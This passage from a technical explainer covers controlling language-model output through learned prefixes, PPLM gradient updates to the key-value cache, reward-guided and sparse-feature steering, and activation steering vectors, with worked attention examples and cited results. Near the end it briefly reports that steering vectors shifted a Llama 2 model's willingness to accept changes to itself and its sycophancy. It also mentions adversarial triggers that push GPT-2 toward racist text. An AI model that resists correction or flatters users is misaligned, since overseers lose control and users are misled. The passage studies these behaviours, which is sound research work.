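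where $\phi$ stands for the frozen weights and $\theta$ for the numbers in the prefix $P_\theta$. The software passes the error back through the whole model but changes only $\theta$. Training therefore requires access to the model's weights.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each layer holds a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every position, so one prefix position takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. Li and Liang trained about 250,000 numbers for two of their datasets, enough for five positions and roughly 0.1% of the model's 345 million weights. Five prompt-tuning vectors would take 5,120 numbers.

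Li and Liang tested prefix-tuning on tasks, mainly turning tables of data into sentences, rather than on controlling attributes. They scored these sentences with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts on a scale of 0 to 100. On restaurant descriptions, prefix-tuning scored 69.7 and full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, scored 68.2. On another dataset, with subjects absent from training, prefix-tuning scored 45.6 and fine-tuning 27.7. The difference was narrower with a larger GPT-2, at 47.7 and 43.1. Prefix-tuning did slightly worse than fine-tuning at summarising news articles.

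Li and Liang also trained vectors at the embedding layer alone, which is close to prompt tuning. The restaurant score fell to 62.2 with ten vectors, and twenty vectors did no better.

When Li and Liang adjusted a prefix's keys and values directly, training was unstable, so they had a large feed-forward network generate them from a smaller matrix and discarded the network afterwards. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the benefit to the link this creates between each key and its value, which reduces the number of examples needed. With few examples, starting the prefix from the activations of real words worked much better than starting from random numbers, even with an irrelevant word such as "elephant".

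### How a prefix changes an attention head

A learned prefix influences the text only through attention. Take one head at token $i$, and let $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}$ be its score for token $j$. Without a prefix, the head's output is

$$o_i=\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{ij}}v_j,\qquad Z_i=\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{ij}}$$

(The matrix $W_O$ is left out because it acts on every term in the same way.) A prefix adds $m$ keys and values. Let $s'_{ir}$ be the score for prefix position $r$, $v'_r$ its value, and $Z'_i=\sum_r e^{s'_{ir}}$. Softmax now divides by $Z_i+Z'_i$, and the sum splits into two parts:

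$$o_i^{\text{new}}=\alpha_i\,u_i+(1-\alpha_i)\,o_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{Z'_i}{Z_i+Z'_i},\qquad u_i=\frac{1}{Z'_i}\sum_{r=1}^{m}e^{s'_{ir}}v'_r$$

The new output is a weighted average of the old output $o_i$ and the prefix's contribution $u_i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the prefix. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derive this in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*

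Suppose a head at "was" reads "The soup was" after a prefix of one vector:

| | Prefix | The | soup | was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the score | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Attention without the prefix | – | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Attention with the prefix | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Let each value have two numbers, the first for soup and the second for praise. "Soup" has the value (1, 0), the prefix (0, 2) and the other tokens (0, 0). Without the prefix, the head's output is (0.75, 0). With it, the output is

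$$0.2\,(0,2)+0.8\,(0.75,0)=(0.6,\,0.4)$$

The later layers now receive a signal of praise, which can raise the probability of "delicious", but the signal about soup is weaker. A stronger prefix always weakens the head's signal about the text. If the prefix's exponential were 8 instead of 2, for example, its share would rise to 0.5 and the output would be (0.375, 1).

### What a prefix cannot change

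In the example, every word loses a fifth of its attention, so "soup" still gets six times as much as "The". Any prefix scales the attention to every text token $j$ by the same factor, from $a_{ij}$ to $(1-\alpha_i)\,a_{ij}$, so within a layer it cannot change the relative attention among the tokens of the text. Full fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

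The added part is limited as well. With a single prefix vector, $u_i$ always equals $v'_1$, and the text affects only how much of $v'_1$ the head adds. A prefix of $m$ vectors can in principle combine $m$ directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way regardless of the text.

One experiment showed a limit of learned prefixes using a transformer with one layer and one head, trained to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a one-vector prefix reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

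A second model had learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input specified the task, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98% and lowered accuracy on the others to about zero. Prefixes could also combine skills. In a deeper model, one reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, a task the model had not been trained on. But a prefix reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which needs a different skill.

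Attribute control usually resembles the four-task case. A language model trained on many reviews can already continue "The soup was" with praise or complaint, so the prefix only has to select praise. The limit matters more for attributes the model has never learned to produce, such as a private notation. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from probability theory. It treats a prompt as evidence that conditions a Bayesian predictor, and finds target tasks for which no prompt is optimal and only changing the weights helps.

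Real models have many layers, and there the limit is weaker. A prefix at layer 1 changes the hidden states that layer 2 reads, and with them layer 2's queries and keys. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $H$ be the matrix that compares two tokens in layer 2, and $\mu$ the vector that a one-vector prefix adds in layer 1. Apart from a scaling factor, the new score is

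$$\big((1-\alpha_i)o_i+\alpha_i\mu\big)^{\!\top} H\,\big((1-\alpha_j)o_j+\alpha_j\mu\big)$$

Multiplying this out gives a term $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H o_j$, which can draw attention towards tokens that match $\mu$ and so change the relative attention. But the only term that compares the contents of the two tokens is still $o_i^\top H o_j$, with the old matrix $H$. Petrov and colleagues expect deep models to remain limited for this reason. In a four-layer model, a prefix scored 0% on the counting task, while LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights, reached 92% accuracy with the same number of trained values. These are toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to large ones.

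Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that explanation for large models. They removed the prefix positions from the last layer's attention in Llama 2 7B, rescaled the remaining weights, and found a clearly different pattern among the real tokens. This result is consistent with the two-layer calculation and does not contradict the limit within a single layer. The comparison used only one example from each of two datasets, so it shows that large changes can occur, but not how common they are.

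Wang and colleagues confirmed that prefix-tuning can perform badly. Given one training example for each of 28 emotions, Llama 2 named the emotion in a comment correctly 5.6% of the time with prefix-tuning and 36.2% with LoRA. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 21.2% and 26.8%. They attribute the poor results to the trade-off in the weighted average, where a large $\alpha_i$ weakens the influence of the text and a small one weakens that of the prefix. Their method instead adds a trained function of the query outside the softmax, so that it doesn't reduce the weight on the text. It reached 45.2% with Llama 2 and 37.3% with Qwen2.5-3B. The new function is also more flexible than a prefix, so the gain may not come entirely from removing the trade-off. They also report only one learning rate, and Li and Liang had found that training a prefix directly is very sensitive to the learning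 rate.

### Proofs that a prefix can do anything

Several proofs seem to contradict the limit. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer network with random weights.

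Hsu and Lai's construction shows why there is no contradiction. The input is a single vector $x$, so there is no attention among several tokens to rearrange. Each prefix vector stores a sample point $x_r$ and the function's value $y_r$ at that point, and the head's output is close to

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_r \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-x_r\rVert^2/2h^2\big)\,y_r}{\sum_r \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-x_r\rVert^2/2h^2\big)}$$

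This is a weighted average of the stored values. Points near $x$ get the most weight, and $h$ sets how near they must be. In the notation above, $\alpha_i$ is almost 1, so the answer comes almost entirely from $u_i$. The prefix works as a lookup table, and greater precision requires more vectors.

*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that proving a suitable prefix exists does not show that training can find it. Some fixed models also have no suitable prefix for some tasks. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) construct datasets that a given single transformer layer cannot memorise, however long the prompt is.

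### Training a prefix for an attribute

The simplest way to get a prefix that makes text positive is to train it on positive reviews, but the loss rewards everything that makes those reviews more predictable. A prefix trained on positive film reviews will learn to mention actors and plots as well as to praise, just as CTRL's rating code brought in shopping vocabulary.

*Contrastive prefixes*, a method by Qian and colleagues, reduce this problem by training the prefixes for opposing attributes together. In addition to the usual loss, a text $x$ with attribute $a$ contributes

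$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}=-\ln\frac{p(x\mid P_a)}{\sum_{a'}p(x\mid P_{a'})}$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities. The positive prefix now has to make a positive review more probable than the negative prefix does. Mentions of actors raise both probabilities, so their effect cancels out if the positive and negative reviews are about the same kinds of films.

*LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a contrastive system with ordinary prefix-tuning on GPT-2 Medium, using learned prefixes of 20 vectors to control topic. A classifier found the wanted topic in 88.7% of the contrastive system's 64-token texts and 70.8% of prefix-tuning's. Training may not explain the whole difference. In the sentiment tests, both systems used the same words, "Very positive:" or "Very negative:", instead of learned vectors, and the contrastive system still led by 83.7% to 67.5%,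 so the two systems must also have differed in how they used a prefix.

*DisCup*, by Zhang and Song, brings an attribute model into the training. At each position of a training text, the frozen language model proposes its most probable next tokens. The attribute model, here called a discriminator, scores how well each candidate fits the attribute. Training then adjusts the prefix to favour the candidates with high scores, $C^+$, over those with low scores, $C^-$. In simplified form, the loss is

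$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{w\in C^+}\ln p(w\mid P,x_{<t})-\sum_{w\in C^-}\ln\big(1-p(w\mid P,x_{<t})\big)$$

After "The soup was", the first sum rewards a higher probability for "delicious", and the second penalises any probability left on "awful". Ordinary training would reward only the word that came next in the review. Because the candidates come from the language model, training also pushes the prefix less towards copying the wording of the training texts. However, the prefix inherits the discriminator's mistakes, and the discriminator has difficulty judging unfinished texts.

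The discriminator is needed only during training, so generation takes one forward pass per token. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) classes DisCup as a hybrid, along with methods that change next-token probabilities during generation. Classified by where control is applied, DisCup is an input method, because only the prefix remains during generation.

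### Combining attributes

When a user places a prefix for positive sentiment and another for sport before the text, the two interfere because each takes a share of the same attention. In the soup example, the text's exponentials add up to 8 and the positive prefix has 2, so the prefix gets 20% of the attention. If the sport prefix has 10, the total rises to 20. The sport prefix then gets 50%, the positive prefix drops to 10%, and the text drops from 80% to 40%. The prefixes were trained separately, so nothing keeps the shares in balance, and the balance can differ between attention heads.

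When a sport prefix and a positive-sentiment prefix are trained separately and then combined, the mismatch with their training grows in deeper layers. The sport prefix changes the hidden states in the first layers, so the queries that attend to the positive prefix in later layers differ from those used in its training. The training texts can also conflict. If the positive prefix was trained on film reviews and the sport prefix on news reports, one also makes the output more like a review and the other makes it more like a news report.

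Averaging the two prefixes keeps them from competing for attention, but the averaged prefix may not produce good text. Prefixes that work well may occupy an irregular region of vector space, so the midpoint between two of them can lie outside it.

*Prior CTG* addresses this by averaging in a simpler space. First, an encoder turns each training text into a vector $g$, from which a small network makes a prefix that lets GPT-2 Medium reproduce the text. Texts with the same attribute then form a cloud of such vectors, often with an irregular shape. Next, Prior CTG trains an invertible network $f$, called a normalizing flow, that maps each attribute's cloud to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution:

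$$\ln p(g\mid a)=\ln \mathcal N\big(f(g);\,\mu_a,\sigma_a^2\big)+\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial g}\right|$$

The last term accounts for how $f$ stretches and squeezes space. To combine attributes, the system draws a vector from each attribute's Gaussian and takes a weighted average $z$, which also follows a Gaussian. Because $f$ is invertible, the system can compute $g=f^{-1}(z)$ and turn the result into a single prefix.

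The model then receives only one prefix, so its attention is not divided between two. Averages of Gaussian samples also tend to stay in regions that the flow has learned to map back to usable vectors. The midpoint between "positive" and "sport" may still not give a positive text about sport, particularly if few training texts were both. Lorandi and Belz list Prior CTG as able to control sentiment and topic together, but DisCup for sentiment alone.

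### Learned prefixes in longer texts

If attention were spread evenly, a learned prefix, like a system prompt, would receive a smaller share $\alpha_i$ as the text grows. A prefix of $m=20$ vectors would receive 4% at position $l=500$. Yang and colleagues found that measured attention to the prefix fell roughly in inverse proportion to length. The contrastive system's accuracy on topics also fell, from 88.7% for texts of 64 tokens to 69.2% for texts of 512 tokens.

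Their correction adds $c\,\ln(l/m)$ to the attention scores of the prefix, which multiplies its exponentials by $(l/m)^c$. With equal scores and $c=\tfrac12$, the value they used for these tests, the prefix's share at position 500 is

$$\frac{\sqrt{25}\cdot 20}{\sqrt{25}\cdot 20+480}\approx 17\%$$

The correction needs no training and no extra forward passes. It raised topic accuracy from 69.2% to 73.9% at 512 tokens, and from 88.7% to 90.2% at 64. Accuracy still fell by 16 points from 64 to 512 tokens, compared with almost 20 without the correction, so fading attention seems to cause part of the decline, but there may also be other causes. Perplexity at 512 tokens rose from 22.8 to 33.4, so the stronger control may have made the text less fluent.

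A prefix can also depend on the input. *SynEHR* (2026), which generates artificial patient records, trains a module to read a patient's earlier visits and produce a prefix for that patient. The same approach could give a complaint and a thank-you letter different prefixes for politeness. Texts then don't all have to share one fixed set of vectors, but attention within a layer is still subject to the same limit.

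### Between the input and the hidden states

Like an instruction, a learned prefix comes before the text and takes up positions in the key-value cache. Removing it restores the original model exactly. One copy of the model can use prefixes for many attributes and can process requests with different prefixes in the same batch, which Li and Liang suggest for personalised models.

Prompt tuning remains close to the input because the model computes the keys and values from the trained vectors. Prefix-tuning writes keys and values directly into the cache at every layer, so it sets part of the model's internal state. Petrov and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which any written prompt has an equivalent set of embedding vectors, and any such set has an equivalent prefix of keys and values, but the reverse does not hold. They also compared written prompts with embedding vectors in a 7-billion-parameter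 LLaMA model. Starting the model with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn gave 24,426 different continuations, while varying a single trained vector gave at least 46,812.

A service that accepts only text cannot load a learned prefix. A prefix trained for one model also will not generally work in another, because the second model may have a different number or size of layers, and its weights give the same vectors a different effect. Learned vectors are harder to check than an instruction because they need not correspond to any words.

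## Changing hidden states by gradient while the model writes

A developer can compute gradients while the model is writing a text and use them to change its hidden states for that text, whereas a learned prefix is fixed by training before generation begins. The best-known method of this kind is the plug and play language model (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged and needs only an attribute model that can score the text, so a user can control a different attribute by swapping the attribute model.

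### The PPLM algorithm

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was". When the model processes "was", the key-value cache $H_t$ holds the keys and values of "The" and "soup" at every layer. PPLM computes a change $\Delta H_t$ to this cache in six steps:

1. The model runs an ordinary forward pass, which gives the next-token probabilities $p$.
2. The attribute model computes $\log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)$, its estimate of how likely the text is to have attribute $a$. At the start, $\Delta H_t$ is zero.
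3. A backward pass through the language model computes the gradient of this score, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each number in the cache.
4. The software adds a small step in the direction of the gradient to $\Delta H_t$.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the changed cache, for a total of three updates for topics and ten for sentiment.
6. A new forward pass with the cache $H_t+\Delta H_t$ gives the changed probabilities $\tilde p$, and the software samples the next token.

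If $\delta$ is the gradient from step 3, the update in step 4 is

$$\Delta H_t \;\leftarrow\; \Delta H_t+\frac{\alpha}{\lVert\delta\rVert^{\gamma}}\,\delta$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets the strength of control. Dividing the gradient by its length, separately for each layer, keeps a steep gradient from causing a large jump. With $\gamma=1$, the value used for sentiment, each layer's step has length $\alpha$.

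For topics, the attribute model is just a list of words $B$, and the score is the logarithm of their total probability as the next token:

$$\log p(a\mid x)=\log\sum_{w\in B}p(w\mid x_{\le t})$$

If the list contained only "delicious", the score after "The soup was" would be $\ln 0.30=-1.20$. A topic word needs to appear somewhere in the text but not at every position, so for topics PPLM divides each gradient by the largest one so far. This makes the updates smaller where no listed word fits.

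For sentiment, the attribute model is a linear classifier with about 1,000 weights per attribute, trained on film reviews. Its input is the average of the language model's final hidden states, including one for the next token. The language model has not chosen that token yet, and gradients cannot pass through a random choice, so PPLM feeds the model an average of all the candidates' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

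### Why PPLM changes only the cache

PPLM needs to change only the cache, because earlier text affects later tokens only through it. The changes stay in the cache as the model generates more tokens, and Dathathri and colleagues describe them as gradual reinterpretations of the past. When controlling the topic, PPLM changes only the cache entries of the five most recent tokens, which made the text more fluent.

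PPLM edits the cache entries of real words, whereas a learned prefix adds new entries. In the earlier example of an attention head at "was", "soup" had 75% of the attention and the value (1, 0), with the first number representing soup and the second praise. If an update changes this value to (1, 0.4), the head's output becomes (0.75, 0.3). This adds a praise signal without weakening the soup signal, whereas the prefix weakened it. An update can also change the keys, and therefore the relative attention among the words, which a prefix cannot do within a layer.

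### Two guards on fluency

The attribute model was trained on real sentences, so its scores are unreliable on other inputs. Following its gradient alone soon leads to cache states that score as highly positive but produce nonsense. Dathathri and colleagues compare these states to the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. PPLM uses the original model's probabilities in two ways to avoid such states.

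One guard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The updates then increase

$$\log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)-\lambda\sum_w\tilde p(w)\ln\frac{\tilde p(w)}{p(w)}$$

with $\lambda=0.01$. The sum is zero when the two distributions are equal, and becomes large when $\tilde p$ favours tokens that the original model considers very unlikely.

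The other guard acts at sampling. The software draws the next token from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions,

$$p_{\text{final}}(w)\;\propto\;\tilde p(w)^{g}\,p(w)^{1-g}$$

with $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the updates give a probability of 0.5 each to "delicious", which originally had 0.30, and to a nonsense token that originally had one in a million. With $g=0.9$, their final probabilities are 0.78 and 0.22. The KL penalty affects the cache and therefore later tokens too, while the geometric mean affects only the current choice.

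These guards fail if the steps are too large. When Dathathri and colleagues had the model continue "The potato" on the topic of science, a step size of 0.01 gave readable text about health research. At 0.05, the text soon repeated "experiment" endlessly. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens reduced this kind of repetition. The usable range is narrow, because unusual combinations such as "The potato" with religion needed step sizes of 0.02 or 0.03.

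### What the updates and reranking each contribute

PPLM can also use the attribute model to rerank finished texts. It generates ten, discards the repetitive ones and keeps those with the highest scores. Dathathri and colleagues tested the updates and reranking separately and together, using a GPT-2 with 345 million weights. People judged whether each text had the wanted attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5:

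| Method | On topic | Fluency | Wanted sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Updates and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The paper's running text swaps the first two topic figures. For topics, the updates accounted for nearly all of the gain and made the text slightly less fluent. For sentiment, updates alone did no better than reranking alone and made the text much less fluent. Perplexity did not reflect this loss of fluency, falling slightly from 42.1 to 41.8.

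Dathathri and colleagues attribute the success of reranking on sentiment to base rates. GPT-2 often writes negative text without any control, so a batch of ten is likely to contain some. This explains why reranking raised the share of suitable texts from 34.8% to 54.8% when the target was negative sentiment, but not why the share rose from 3.7% to 28.1% when the target was positive. Positive texts were initially rarer than texts on the average topic.

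A second reason is that they kept only the best text of ten for sentiment, but the best three for topics. At a base rate of 11.1%, about one text in ten is on the right topic, so even with a perfect ranking, only about a third of the texts kept would be on topic. Keeping one text instead of three would raise that limit to between 60% and 70%. The result for topics was 15.8%, well below the lower limit, so the word lists were probably also a poor measure of topic. A text can be about science without using the listed words, or use them while being about something else.

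Updates and reranking work well together on sentiment because the updates make suitable texts common enough that a batch of ten contains several. Reranking can then pick a good one and reject the broken ones, which restores some of the fluency lost through the updates.

Updating the hidden states without reranking worked well against adversarial triggers, which are strings designed to make GPT-2 write racist text. Dathathri and colleagues reversed the sign of a toxicity classifier's gradient and reduced the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6%, perhaps because a trigger acts through its cached keys and values, which the updates change directly. They also tested three ordinary openings that named ethnic or religious groups. The share of toxic texts fell from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4% for two of them, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

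The experiments also measured CTRL's control accuracy, which the CTRL paper did not report. On the five topics for which CTRL has a code, people judged 50.0% of its texts to be on topic, compared with 56.0% for PPLM with reranking. On sentiment, CTRL scored 76.7% and PPLM 70.0%. PPLM roughly matched a model almost five times as large that had been trained for control, though it had the advantage of selecting from ten texts.

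### Is changing hidden states better than reweighting the output?

Dathathri and colleagues conclude from the topic results that shifting meaning in the hidden states is more effective than reweighting the output probabilities. They directly compared PPLM with a simple baseline that multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11. With the baseline, 35.7% of texts were on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM with reranking.

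PPLM does make related words more likely as well as the listed ones, while the baseline raises the probability of the listed words only. In one text controlled for science, "question" and "philosophers" came before the first listed word, "laws". Yet the baseline, which the paper calls weak, did better than PPLM on two of the seven topics, scoring 63.3% against 40.6% on legal texts and 33.3% against 27.2% on military ones.

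For sentiment, the baseline multiplied each candidate's probability by the classifier's estimate for the text including that candidate. It reached 18.9%, no better than the plain model, probably because the classifier averages over all the tokens. One more token hardly changes the average, so "delicious" and "awful" get almost the same factor. Later decoding methods, such as GeDi and DExperts, use attribute models better suited to choosing the next token and give much stronger control than this baseline. The experiment shows that PPLM beat a crude form of reweighting, but it doesn't show that changing hidden states is better in general than controlling text at decoding.

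Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, let every method choose from ten replies, which made the comparison fairer in one respect. They used a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations and six attributes, including positive, negative and sport. People again found PPLM's replies closer to the wanted attribute than those of word-level reweighting, so choosing among replies does not explain the whole advantage, though word-level reweighting is still a simple method to compare against. PPLM's text lost its fluency once the step size and number of updates passed a certain point, and the usable range was narrower for negative replies than for positive ones.

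Their own solution was to use PPLM only to generate training replies for adapters, which are small modules added to each layer of the frozen model. A separate classifier found the wanted attribute in 70.0% of the adapters' replies and 49.5% of PPLM's. The adapters were about a thousand times faster because they need no gradients during generation, but their replies were less varied and often relied on a few words such as "horrible" and "terrible". Each new attribute also needs its own training, which PPLM was meant to avoid.

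### Predicting the finished text

PPLM's attribute model scores the text up to the next token, although the user cares about the finished text. RE-Control, a 2024 method by Kong and colleagues, instead trains a small network $V$ to predict the final reward, such as a rating for helpfulness, from the current hidden state. Training pushes $V$ to match the actual reward at the last token and its own prediction for the next state at every earlier token, so information about the final reward gradually spreads back to the earlier tokens.

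During generation, the software adds a vector $u$ to the last hidden state $h$, just before the model computes the logits, and improves it by

$$u\leftarrow u+\alpha\,\nabla V(h+u)$$

The gradient passes through a three-layer network instead of the whole language model, so many more updates are practical. But training that network takes a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports that Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts from one dataset.

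In *Pref-CTRL*, Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026) also trained $V$ to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. They used 100 updates per token. Three language models judged whether the resulting answers were better than answers people had preferred. On one dataset, one judge chose a 7-billion-parameter model's answers 66.8% of the time with RE-Control and 73.5% with Pref-CTRL, but another judge's rate rose only from 53.5% to 53.7%.

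The gain over generating several answers and keeping the best was also small for two of the three judges. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, Pref-CTRL won 85.7%, 84.3% and 73.6% of comparisons with the three judges, and the simpler method won 85.3%, 78.9% and 72.1%. As with sentiment in the PPLM experiments, selecting the best answer compares well with changing hidden states when the model already produces good answers fairly often.

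### A cheaper KL guard

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add vectors at the same place, but with a more exact guard. Adding $u$ to the last hidden state adds $W_Uu$ to the logits, so its effect on the next token is easy to calculate. For small changes,

$$\operatorname{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_{w\sim p}\big[(W_Uu)_w\big]$$

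In the soup example, suppose $u$ raises the logit of "delicious" by 1 and leaves the others alone. The variance is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, so the estimate is 0.105, close to the exact value of 0.122. If $u$ raises all four logits by 1, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. A penalty on the length of $u$ would discourage even this harmless change. The approximation gets worse as the changes grow.

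The method generates several complete answers, scores them, and adjusts the vectors to make the better answers more likely while keeping the penalty small. It needs only the scores, not their gradient, so the scoring program can be a black box. With the same number of answers as simple selection, it achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. Variety and coherence were about the same as with simple selection. The models had 1 to 14 billion weights, and the tasks were answering questions and writing code.

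### Searching over sparse features

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, change the attention queries at one middle layer, and with them what the model retrieves from the text, without writing directly to the residual stream. The method starts from a complete draft and does not work token by token as PPLM does. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained beforehand, expresses the queries as combinations of a few active features $z$. Each attribute $k$ has a prototype $c_k$, the average of these features over example texts, and the score is

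$$P(a=k\mid z)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z-c_j\rVert^2}}$$

Gradient steps move $z$ towards the wanted prototype and away from the others until the gradient is close to zero. This took between 107 and 422 steps in the tests.

In the main test, models wrote paths through a grid with walls, and the attribute was a short path, a safe path that keeps away from walls, or a long path. A program could check every answer. The models had first been fine-tuned on the task. For Qwen3-4B, the success rates were:

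| Method | Short | Safe | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 29.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Fixed direction added to hidden states | 53.9% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Gradient search on queries | 54.0% | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| Gradient search on sparse features | 55.5% | 15.2% | 8.4% |

Gradient search helped most with safe paths, but still failed on about 85% of them. The sparse features themselves added less than two points. In a second test, the method had to write feedback for programming students at a given one of six cognitive levels, such as "understand" or "create". It produced the right level 25.4% or 27.1% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

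The second test also shows that a penalty on distance from the original features can be too strong. When Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas applied one, about three quarters or more of the texts came out as "evaluate", the model's usual level, whichever level they had asked for.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, gradient search without sparse features raised Qwen's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 0.675 to 0.741. Using a fixed direction raised it to 0.691 and changed the next-token probabilities much more.

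### When the gradient becomes a fixed direction

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) train a small non-linear classifier on the hidden states of one layer and move the states along the gradient of its scores. This also avoids a backward pass through the language model. Because one classifier covers all the attributes, the method can steer toward two tones at once by following the gradient of their average score.

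A separate classifier at the model's final layer measured the results. For single attributes, the gradient method raised the target's probability by 0.17 to 0.56, while adding a fixed direction raised it by 0.02 to 0.43. With three attributes at once, neither method raised it by more than 0.09. A language model also compared the outputs for the 15 combinations on which the two methods differed most. It rated the gradient method better in ten of them, but in only two of the five with three attributes. The gradient method therefore seems to work better for single attributes than for the combinations it was designed for.

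The gradient method preserved other abilities well. On 171 MMLU questions, the accuracy of a small Llama model stayed at 57.3%, while fixed directions lowered it to as low as 52.8%. Large steps still made the text incoherent, and neither method was clearly better when both acted on all layers.

The gradient method differs from adding a fixed direction only because the classifier is non-linear. A linear classifier gives a hidden state $h$ the score $w\cdot h+b$, and the gradient of this score is $w$ for every $h$. Each update would add the same vector regardless of the text, so a developer could compute it once and skip the gradients during generation.

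## Adding a fixed direction to hidden states

Steering adds a precomputed vector to a model's hidden states, so generation needs neither gradients nor an attribute model. Developers usually get the vector by comparing texts that have the attribute with texts that lack it.

### From example texts to a steering vector

Suppose a developer wants positive restaurant reviews. The most common method has four steps:

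1. Collect a set $D^+$ of positive reviews and a set $D^-$ of negative ones.
2. Run the model on each review $x$ and record the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ at one layer $\ell$, either at a single token or averaged over the tokens.
3. Subtract the mean for the negative reviews from the mean for the positive ones. The difference is the steering vector $v$.
4. While the model writes a new text, multiply $v$ by the steering strength $\alpha$ and add it to the hidden states at layer $\ell$.

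In symbols,

$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h^{(\ell)}(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h^{(\ell)}(x),\qquad h_i^{(\ell)}\leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)}+\alpha v$$

The subtraction removes what the two sets have in common. Suppose again that a hidden state has only two numbers, one for soup and one for praise. If the positive reviews have the states (1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.7) and the negative ones (0.9, −0.6) and (0.3, −0.8), the means are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.7), so $v$ is (0, 1.5). Soup cancels out because its mean is the same in both sets. Any other systematic difference between the sets, such as a dessert theme in the positive reviews, remains in the vector. Adding $v$ with a negative strength steers the text towards complaints.

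Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and no single number represents praise. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent many attributes as directions in the space of hidden states.

An early version, activation addition, needs only one pair of prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted the hidden states of "Hate" from those of "Love" and added the difference to the hidden states near the start of the user's prompt. With a vector for weddings, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's texts contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. Vectors made from other single words raised the share of texts on the topic by only 5 to 20%, except the vector for "art", which fell below that range.

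A direction computed from a single pair of prompts also captures any unrelated differences between them. To average these out, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The method then adds the mean difference between their hidden states at every token after the user's prompt.

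In Llama 2 13B, the average probability of answers in which the model accepts changes to itself rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at a strength of 1 and fell to 0.45 at a strength of −1. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, did not work on such questions, as the probability of sycophantic answers fell from 0.63 to 0.60 at strength 1 and to 0.56 at strength −1. In free-text answers, though, GPT-4's ratings of all seven behaviours moved in the intended direction.

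*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) acts on attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. It trains a classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones and shifts the outputs of the heads whose classifiers are most accurate. Many classifiers did no better than chance, so choosing heads this way avoids changing those that carry little information about truth.

### Other sources of directions

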